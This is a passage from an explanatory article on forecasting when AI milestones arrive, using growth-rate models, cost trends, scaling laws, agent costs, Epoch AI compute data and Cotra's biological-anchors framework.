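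where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the chance that the resource is above the threshold in year t. The second adds the paths that crossed earlier and fell back. In the example, the chance of being above the threshold after 16 years is 6.7%, and the chance of having reached it at some point is 7.6%. The larger figure is the right one for a milestone that counts permanently once reached.

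A random walk with zero drift still reaches every threshold eventually, but Singpurwalla notes that the mean and variance of the waiting time are infinite.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data. With m years of data and independent yearly shocks, the estimate has a variance of s²/m, and the error grows with every year of the forecast. The expected squared error in the level of the resource τ years ahead is

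s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated growth rate. They are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. With five years of data and a 20-year horizon, the second term is four times the first.

Dividing the typical error in the level by the growth rate g gives an approximate error in the date. For the 20-year wait, the standard deviation is 3.0 years if the growth rate is known, 4.2 if it is estimated from 20 years of data, and 6.7 if it is estimated from five. More frequent measurements over the same five years would not help, because the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last values. If the error in that estimate is normally distributed, there is also some chance that growth is zero or negative, so the mean waiting time is again infinite in principle. Here that chance is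 only about 0.04%, and the median remains close to 20 years.

### How well the error formula works for real technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested this model on the costs of real technologies. They took 66 cost histories, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. These cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and many contain only 15 or 20 yearly observations.

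They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. For each possible starting year, they estimated the rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool errors across technologies as different as transistors and beer, they divided each error by the technology's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes.

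Squared errors grew with the horizon τ roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as they would be if yearly shocks were independent. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63, the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors.

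They chose 0.63 to fit the errors, but direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The evidence that errors grow with the horizon is therefore stronger than the explanation of why they are so large. Forecasts also improved as the record lengthened from four years to 16, which suggests that older data remained relevant despite occasional breaks in trend.

The test favours trend forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, and judged significance using the full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They also studied unit costs, whereas resources such as computing power or money are quantities. Their preliminary work suggested that quantities produced depart from exponential growth more systematically than unit costs do.

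Their estimates of yearly improvement and volatility can go directly into the first-passage formulas. The table shows how long costs take to fall tenfold, assuming the trend is known and the yearly shocks are independent.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Mean time to a tenfold fall (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 | 1.0 |
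| Solar modules | 10% | 23.0 | 7.2 |

The hindcasts suggest doubling the squared error, which would raise the standard deviations by about 40%. Uncertainty about the trend would raise them further, most of all for solar modules, because they take the longest to reach their threshold.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast solar module prices up to 2030. In their central forecast, the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030. The formula gives a 95% range of roughly $0.02 to $1.20, and a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. They also calculated when solar modules would match the price of a hypothetical rival that started at a third of the price and stayed level on average. The central date was 11 years away regardless of how volatile the rival's price was. The volatility changed only how quickly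 the probability of a match rose around that date.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise for 51 products and technologies using experience curves, which assume that cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles, rather than by a constant percentage each year. The two rules forecast about equally well, because cumulative production usually grows exponentially, and the rules then make the same prediction. If production grows at a constant rate, even their error formulas are identical. However, the experience-curve forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

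In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) later tested expert and model-based forecasts of energy costs against the costs observed in 2019. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the true cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work. But for five of the six technologies, both methods' median forecasts were too high, so progress was faster than expected.

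Farmer and Lafond had found a slight bias the other way, with progress a little slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. The 2019 comparison covers at most ten years and a few energy technologies whose costs tend to move together, so it is weak evidence that trend forecasts are generally too cautious. The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is somewhat stronger, since Meng and colleagues also found that experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'.

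### When the threshold is uncertain

Forecasters often know the growth rate better than the threshold. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks what people could build with the AI methods of 2020 and a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more computing power, and how likely it is that this would include AI that transforms the world. It treats this question as the main point of disagreement about when such AI will arrive.

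One simple way to express ignorance is to treat the threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of W orders of magnitude above the present level. The resource covers g of them each year, so the probability of arrival in any given year, as judged at the start, is

g / W

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 12 orders of magnitude, growth of one order of magnitude a year gives an 8.3% probability of reaching it in each of the next 12 years. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, estimates growth at about this rate, with half coming from computing power and half from better algorithms. Growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year gives 2.5% for each of the next 40 years. If the threshold has only an 80% probability of being in the range, these yearly probabilities fall to 6.7% and 2%. The yearly probability is proportional to the growth rate, which is the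 basis for the claim that AI either arrives by about 2030 or becomes less likely to arrive in each later year as growth slows.

These probabilities are fixed at the start, but the chance of arrival next year changes as time passes without the milestone. Each year without arrival rules out the part of the range that the resource has covered, and the remaining possibilities become more likely. After t years, the chance for the next year is

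g / (W − g × t)

| Years without arrival | Chance next year, growth of 1 OOM a year | Chance next year, growth of 0.3 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 3.2% |
| 11 | 100% | 3.4% |

The chance reaches 100% because we assume the threshold lies inside the range. If we instead put 20% of the probability beyond the range, and growth is one order of magnitude a year, the chance of reaching the threshold in the next year rises only to 25% after 11 years without reaching it. A year later, growth has covered the whole range, and the forecast depends entirely on the forecaster's beliefs about thresholds beyond it.

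Under other assumptions, the conditional chance stays level or falls. Singpurwalla gives a machine part's unknown threshold an exponential distribution, which makes small distances the most likely. Ruling out those small distances leaves the distribution of the remaining distance unchanged, so with constant growth the conditional chance for the next year stays the same.

The simplest model in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by Tom Davidson, leaves out the resource and treats each calendar year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the approach generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2), or 10% after eight failures and 5% after 18. Davidson finds severe problems with applying Laplace's rule directly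 and replaces it with a family of rules that start from different assumptions. Under all of them, failure lowers the estimated chance of success.

The uniform range and the repeated trials therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same history. Ten years without success suggest that the threshold is near if the forecaster is confident that it lies within a limited range and the resource has covered much of that range, but they suggest that the problem is difficult if the forecaster has no such limit. Ten years in which the resource barely grew would rule out very little of the range.

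### Dividing the uncertainty between threshold and growth

Since T = D/g, the logarithm of the wait is log D − log g. If the errors in the two are independent, their variances add:

Var(log T) = Var(log D) + Var(log g)

The quantity with the larger proportional uncertainty therefore contributes more to the uncertainty in the date. The growth rate matters more as the distance to the threshold increases. The table shows the distance at which the growth rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty, assuming that the threshold is uncertain by two orders of magnitude in either direction and that the growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year is uncertain by a factor of 1.25 in either direction.

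| Central distance (OOM) | Central wait (years) | Range from threshold uncertainty (years) | Range from growth uncertainty (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 to 12 | 6.4 to 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 to 20 | 12.8 to 20 |
| 16 | 32 | 28 to 36 | 25.6 to 40 |

Uncertainty about the threshold matters more when the threshold is four orders of magnitude away, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more at 16, and the two matter about equally at eight. Disagreements about AI thresholds are often large enough to matter more than uncertainty about the growth rate. One commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* read its central estimate as about ten orders of magnitude more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and thought four was a reasonable guess. At 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, computing power would reach the two thresholds 12 years apart. The growth rate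 would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.31 to delay the higher threshold by 12 years.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the natural logarithm of D has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the maximum. The growth rate adds as much uncertainty only if it could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than the central estimate.

Fixing the growth rate at a single value makes the range of forecast dates too narrow, even when most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold. The next table shows when the chance of having reached the threshold is 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming the threshold's probability is spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude.

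| Growth rate (OOM per year) | 10% (years) | 50% (years) | 90% (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| 0.25 or 0.75, equally likely | 2.4 | 12.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.25 or 1, equally likely | 1.9 | 9.6 | 38.4 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate moves the late end of the range by 17 years and the early end by at most half a year. Under a model with a fixed rate of 0.5, the milestone is certain to arrive by year 24, but in the two uncertain cases there is still a 25% chance that it has not arrived by then.

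Matthew Barnett raised this objection to Ajeya Cotra's forecast in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra gave a probability distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide for the computation required, but single estimates for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Cotra described these estimates as tentative and tested other values, but the final distribution did not include the uncertainty about them. Barnett also thought the hardware estimate was too optimistic. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, but according to one analysis, it had halved every 3.5 years over the previous decade.

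The effect grows with the horizon. Over 50 years, the two halving times give gains of 6.0 and 4.3 orders of magnitude. If the threshold were equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 20 orders of magnitude, the difference of 1.7 would change the chance of reaching it by about nine percentage points. Over ten years, the change would be less than two points. Barnett's objection has little effect on the forecast for the first decade but considerably more on the one for mid-century, particularly since errors in the estimates for algorithms and spending could add to the error in hardware.

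A reply to Barnett argued that more uncertainty should also raise the probability of arrival by 2030, because it adds probability to both ends of the distribution. That is correct for a bell-shaped threshold distribution, where each further order of magnitude at the near end is more likely to contain the threshold than the last. Faster growth then raises the probability of early arrival more than an equally large slowdown lowers it. If the threshold is evenly spread, as in the table, the probability of early arrival depends only on the average growth rate. Replacing a rate of 0.5 with an equal chance of 0.25 or 0.75 leaves it unchanged, and lowering the average rate, as Barnett's doubts about hardware would, reduces it.

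## Historical measurements of rising costs and growing resources

The time each step takes depends on the cost ratio, k, and the budget's growth rate, so forecasters need measurements of both. Economists have estimated how research costs rise in established industries, and AI researchers have estimated how a model's error falls as training compute grows. The cost ratios from these estimates range from just above 1 to several million, partly because the fields differ and partly because researchers define a step of progress differently.

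### Research effort behind steady progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth in any field as the product of two terms:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries do not count as more research.

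The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the density of transistors on computer chips doubles about every two years. The pace held for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, an 18-fold decline takes 41 years, which is consistent with the time between the early 1970s and the 2010s.

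Over the two years between doublings, a yearly decline of 6.8% means that the same gain takes about 15% more research, so the cost ratio k is about 1.15 per doubling. Chip makers kept the doublings two years apart by increasing their research effort by about 7% a year. If they had kept it at its starting level, and each doubling had still needed 15% more research than the last, twenty doublings would have taken 205 years instead of 40.

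Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every area they studied. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary of the study, lists medicine and the yields of major crops as other areas where steady improvement requires ever more research spending. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling productivity.

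Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a response to an early version of the paper, objects to using exponential growth as the baseline. It counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which make chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, so the post argues that it isn't odd for it to take 25 times as many researchers. Measured as density added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a millionfold. This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect a forecast, because each doubling still took about 15% more research than the last.

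Other uncertainties do affect the cost ratio. Chip researchers also worked on power consumption and reliability, but the calculation counts only improvements in density. If the share of research that went into density fell over the years, the true cost rose by less than 15% from one doubling to the next. More researchers may also duplicate more of one another's work. Part of the measured rise in cost would then come from crowding, and a smaller research programme would spend less on each doubling. A forecast that cuts the research budget but keeps k at 1.15 would therefore exaggerate the delay.

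### Scaling laws as cost ratios

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Their error at this task is the loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the words that actually follow. A scaling law describes how the loss L falls as training compute C rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss floor, the error that remains however much compute goes into training. A is a constant and α is the exponent. To halve the excess loss (the part above the floor), a developer has to multiply compute by a number k for which k^(−α) = ½. Hence

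k = 2^(1/α)

An exponent of 0.5 gives a cost ratio of 4, an exponent of 0.1 gives 1,024, and an exponent of 0.05 gives about a million. A scaling law with a fixed exponent has the same cost ratio for every halving, so k is constant.

The loss could instead approach its floor exponentially, in which case each halving of the gap between them would require the same additional amount of compute rather than a multiple of the last. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares the two shapes on small models and finds that, with one exception, power laws fit 5 to 100 times better, judged by squared error. This supports a constant ratio between the compute required for successive halvings within the range of the experiments. It is weaker evidence about compute budgets several orders of magnitude larger, where forecasters most need it.

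In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first systematic study of language models, in which they estimated a compute exponent of 0.05 and assumed no floor. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69, with separate exponents for model size and data that together imply a compute exponent of about 0.15. Both estimates are now historical, because developers have replaced the models and many of the training methods behind them.

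Newer estimates still disagree, partly because some fits omit the loss floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that a fit without a floor can easily give an exponent less than half the correct one. Doubling the exponent reduces the cost ratio k to its square root, for example from a million to a thousand. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. It also reports exponents of 0.115 at small scales and 0.032 at large ones. A fit without a floor would produce such a decline, because the curve flattens as the loss nears the floor, but the decline could also mean that k itself rises with scale.

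Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current language models determine the exponents, almost regardless of the data or design details. In their account, one part of the excess loss is inversely proportional to a model's width, another to its depth, and a third to the cube root of training time. Halving all three parts takes twice the width, twice the depth and eight times the training time. The compute for each training step is proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so it also rises eightfold. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 64 times as much total compute, which gives an exponent of 1/6.

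The table converts these exponents into cost ratios. The last column assumes that methods stay the same and that training compute grows 5x a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models.

| Estimate | Exponent | What halves | Cost ratio, k | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.05 | Total loss | 1 million | 8.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.15 | Excess loss | 100 | 2.9 |
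| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | 0.044 | Total loss | 7 million | 9.8 |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, with floor | 0.065 | Excess loss | 43,000 | 6.6 |
| Liu and Gore, 2026 | 0.167 | Excess loss | 64 | 2.6 |

Much of the spread comes from the third column. If the floor is 1.69, a model with a loss of 2.0 is 0.31 above it. Multiplying the model's compute by 100 halves this excess, but the total loss falls only to about 1.85, or by 8%. A fit that has a floor and a cost ratio of 100 can therefore describe almost the same points as one that has no floor and a cost ratio of a million. The two fits diverge when a forecaster extends them, because only the fit without a floor allows the loss to fall below 1.69.

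Small exponents also make better methods valuable. Liu and Gore expect the constant A to depend on data and design even if the exponent does not. If a better design halved A, it would halve the excess loss at every level of compute. With an exponent of 1/6, achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take 64 times as much. Each further halving would still require another 64-fold increase.

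A forecaster who uses a scaling law to predict when a milestone will be reached also has to decide what loss corresponds to that milestone. Forecasts based on the cost per completed task don't require this step.

### The hourly cost of AI agents

Developers also spend compute on running models. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can generate very long texts for a single task, and METR's time horizons measure the best an agent can do with little regard to expense. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much of the growth in time horizons came from rising expenditure. Ord notes that over seven years the models grew 4,000-fold in size and came to generate about 100,000 times as much text per task, though large gains in efficiency offset part of this.

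Ord's measure is the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by the time a skilled human would need for that task. A model that uses $20 of compute on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour, however long the model runs. If time horizons and total costs both grow 3x a year, the hourly cost stays constant. If total costs grow faster than time horizons, the most capable agents become less competitive with people, even as they take on longer tasks.

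Ord could not answer the question using the amount METR spent on testing each model, because METR keeps running a model until its results stop improving, and sometimes goes far past that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the cost of reaching it. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

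Ord marks a "sweet spot" on each model's curve, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. A 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by more than 10% below this point and by less than 10% above it. The "saturation point" comes later, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that the 1% figure is somewhat arbitrary.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The agents cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours. An attempt at a task of that length therefore cost about $525, and half of those attempts failed.

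According to Ord's figures, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per attempt. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. This means the cost rose nearly tenfold with each doubling of task length, whereas the cost of human work only doubles. The tenfold increase describes one model approaching its limit, and a newer model may complete tasks of the same length much more cheaply.

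Ord found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer time horizons to have higher hourly costs, at both sweet spots and saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and concludes that practical use of agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Ord points out. The chart covers few models. Some curves turn up at the end because the models did not submit their answers until the last moment, which makes the plateaus hard to locate. METR seems to have estimated its prices for the OpenAI models based on an older model, so the true costs, including o3's $350 an hour, may be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of dollars, shows the same tendency but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord also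 did not plot hourly cost against release date, so the claim that it rises over time is based on comparing models with different abilities.

One reply to Ord is that the value of the work may rise as fast as its cost. Hourly cost already accounts for longer tasks replacing proportionally more human time, so the reply works only if an hour of a long task is worth more than an hour of a short one. That is plausible where an agent that finishes a whole project saves people from dividing it up and checking the parts, or where the task needs rare expertise. The reply is weaker for routine programming, where an employer can hire a person for $120 an hour.

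The closest test in 2026 data is Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13x a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75x a year, and the rate drops to 4.7x a year after two years.

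These results are compatible with Ord's, because the price of any given ability can fall quickly while the newest abilities cost more and more. They also suggest how long the lag might be between an ability becoming possible and becoming affordable. If agent costs fell 13x a year, work that first cost $350 an hour would match the human price of $120 after five months and reach a tenth of the human price after 16. But if the starting hourly cost of the newest abilities tripled every year, the lag would lengthen by about five months each year.

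Benchmark questions are much shorter than the tasks METR uses, and Roodman and Bye describe them as an imperfect guide to actual market costs. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall in cost reflects investors' willingness to cover AI companies' losses. Another commenter expected a much slower fall for open-ended work, where the cost includes failed attempts and human checking. Scarcity could also slow the decline, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year and supply only 3x to 4x.

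Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides some evidence for the reply about value. It reports that the list-price value of the AI coding work OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. The researchers evidently find more and more uses for the agents. However, OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and the total doesn't show whether the researchers are running more tasks or more expensive ones.

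### Current growth rates of AI resources

The table gives recent estimates for the resources that pay for AI progress, all from Epoch AI.

| Series | What it counts | Period | Yearly multiple | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in the largest language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | Money spent on a leading training run | Recent years | 3.5x | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
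| Anthropic's compute spending | Computing and infrastructure for all purposes | Since 2023 | 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Computing and infrastructure for all purposes | Recent years | 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Hardware price-performance | Chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 | 21 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Fall in the cost of developing a model of given ability | Recent years | About 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
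| New chip capacity | Computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Total chip capacity | Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6x | 0.41 | 8.7 months |
| Agentic inference capacity | Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6x | 0.66 | 5.5 months |
| Largest data centre | Computing power at one site | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | 0.52 | 7 months |

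The first two rows are consistent with the row for price-performance. If training costs grow 3.5x a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, training compute should grow 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measured.

Chip supply grows about 2.5x a year, much more slowly than training compute, because it covers the whole market. Dividing that rate by the yearly gain in price-performance implies that spending grows about 1.7x a year. This is close to the growth in investment by the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI reports quadrupled in roughly the three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 1.6x a year. Leading developers have expanded faster than the market by taking a growing share of its chips. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably still goes to other users, but scaling at the same pace would eventually require total chip production to grow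 faster.

An individual company's spending can also grow faster than the market's because the company started small. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in July to September 2026 alone. A forecaster who applied the resulting growth rate of 4x a year to the AI industry would overestimate the industry's growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year, by more than a factor of two.

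Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chips, Rubin, in the quarter ending in July 2026.

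Total capacity accumulates from quarterly sales, so the two grow at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some time. Suppose sales grew 6x a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5x a year after that. Total capacity would still grow 3.9x in 2024, 2.9x in 2025 and 2.6x in 2026, so a forecaster who looked only at total capacity would notice the slowdown late. Total capacity actually grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which suggests that its growth has slowed nearly to the rate of sales growth.

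The same chips can also provide very different amounts of useful work. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while raw computing power grew 2.6x. Li uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that counts memory and communication between chips as well as the number of operations. Newer chips have improved more on this index than in raw speed, so replacing old chips with new ones raises capacity faster than the count of operations suggests. The estimate covers a single year in which the mix of chips changed quickly, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

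Performance per dollar grows unevenly for a similar reason. It improved by an average of 1.49x a year, but there was almost no improvement until mid-2024, after which it roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The figure of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). It describes the cost of developing a model of a given ability, while the 13x fall in Roodman and Bye's prices describes the cost of using one. Better hardware explains only about 1.5x of that fall. The rest can come from smaller models, better methods of running them, and lower profit margins, so the 13x fall does not measure the rate of algorithmic progress in training.

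### How the choice of data changes a doubling time

Epoch AI's earlier estimate for chip capacity was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3x a year since 2022. The headline referred to total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the trend came from quarterly sales. The newer nine-month figure therefore measures the same thing over a different period. Both figures can be correct. For example, one year of growth at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages 3.3x a year, although no single year grew at that rate. The older figure is higher because its period includes the surge of 2023.

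Epoch AI gave the older doubling time of seven months a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months, which excludes the newer estimate of nine months. The interval shows how precisely the data determine the slope of a single trend line, but doesn't account for the possibility that the slope has changed. For a thousandfold increase, a doubling time of nine months instead of seven delays the date by 1.7 years.

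The table shows how much the choice of window alone can change the doubling time calculated from the quarterly figures behind the older estimate. It uses only Epoch AI's central estimates for Nvidia, in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. Each doubling time is calculated from the first and last quarters of the window.

| Window | Growth in quarterly sales | Doubling time |
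|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2024 | 11.7x in 27 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2023 | 5.8x in 12 months | 4.7 months |
| Third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 | 2.4x in 12 months | 9.4 months |

Two windows of equal length, nine months apart, give doubling times that differ by a factor of two, and the forecast wait for any distant threshold would differ by the same factor. A fit to all the quarters depends less on individual values than a calculation from two endpoints, but it still averages the surge with the years around it. Data from further back give a different doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, which means it doubles every ten months.

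A change in coverage can look like growth. The same table of chip sales includes only Nvidia and Google for 2022 and 2023, and adds AMD, Huawei and Amazon from the start of 2024. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, sales by Nvidia and Google grew 5.9x, but the table's total grew 7.9x because the makers added in 2024 have no earlier figures. The doubling time is 4.0 months when calculated from the raw totals, instead of 4.7.

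Estimates can also smooth out real changes. Where a company reports sales by the year or half-year, Epoch AI divides them among the quarters as if the company sold at a constant rate. Growth within the period then shows up as a jump at its end. The sales data also include chips that have since gone out of service, although Epoch AI thinks this has little effect because recent chips make up most of the total.

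Annualizing growth measured over a short period exaggerates the effect of one-time changes. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Doubling every quarter would mean 16x growth per year, but much of this increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, and the number of chips grew only 65%.

The measured growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 5x a year is based on the five largest models at each date since 2020. Across notable AI models since 2010, training compute has grown about 4.1x a year. A millionfold increase takes 8.6 years at the first rate and 9.8 at the second. The uncertainty in the first estimate affects this time more, since its 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year gives 7.7 to 10 years.

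A doubling time estimated from a series of records depends even more on individual cases. In Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre, a Google site was the largest in August 2024, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's AI company, passed it three weeks later with 100,000 and reached 200,000 in February 2025. The doubling time up to February 2025 is 4.7 months when measured from the Google site and 5.5 months when measured from Colossus. Over the longer period since August 2024, it is seven months.

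Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on the choice of performance level rather than the choice of frontier. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level, which corresponds to halving times of 3.8 and 1.2 months. Some of this variation may come from how long ago models first reached each level, since Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a level is reached. A forecaster who fits a trend to newly reached levels and extends it for several years will therefore overestimate how far prices will fall.

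## Models that date a milestone by the resources it needs

A forecaster who can estimate the resources a milestone needs can date it by projecting when someone will have them. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected the growth of computer power, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that Moravec later revised the date to 2040, and that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s.

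According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, computers reached Moravec's projected power in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. One explanation is that Moravec's threshold was the computation needed to run such a system, and training a neural network takes far more. Later models base the threshold on training compute.

### Cotra's six thresholds

The best known of these is the Biological Anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra judged artificial systems to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones, and so estimated that running a transformative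 model would take about 10^16 operations per second.

The training requirement then follows from

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H is the effective horizon, the seconds of experience it takes to learn whether an attempt succeeded. N is the number of attempts training requires, which rises with the model's size. Cotra's central model had about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Extrapolating N from existing neural networks gives a requirement of roughly 10^30 × H operations.

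Cotra called the horizon length, H, the largest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. A model that handles customer calls can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes. But a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, and feedback on those could take years. Cotra therefore used separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

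Three further estimates skip this calculation or change its inputs. The first counts the operations a brain performs during childhood and adolescence. At 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^24, though Cotra's final median for this anchor was 10^28. The second counts the operations performed over the course of evolution. Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per second per animal, which gives 10^41. The third, the genome anchor, assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained with a long horizon.

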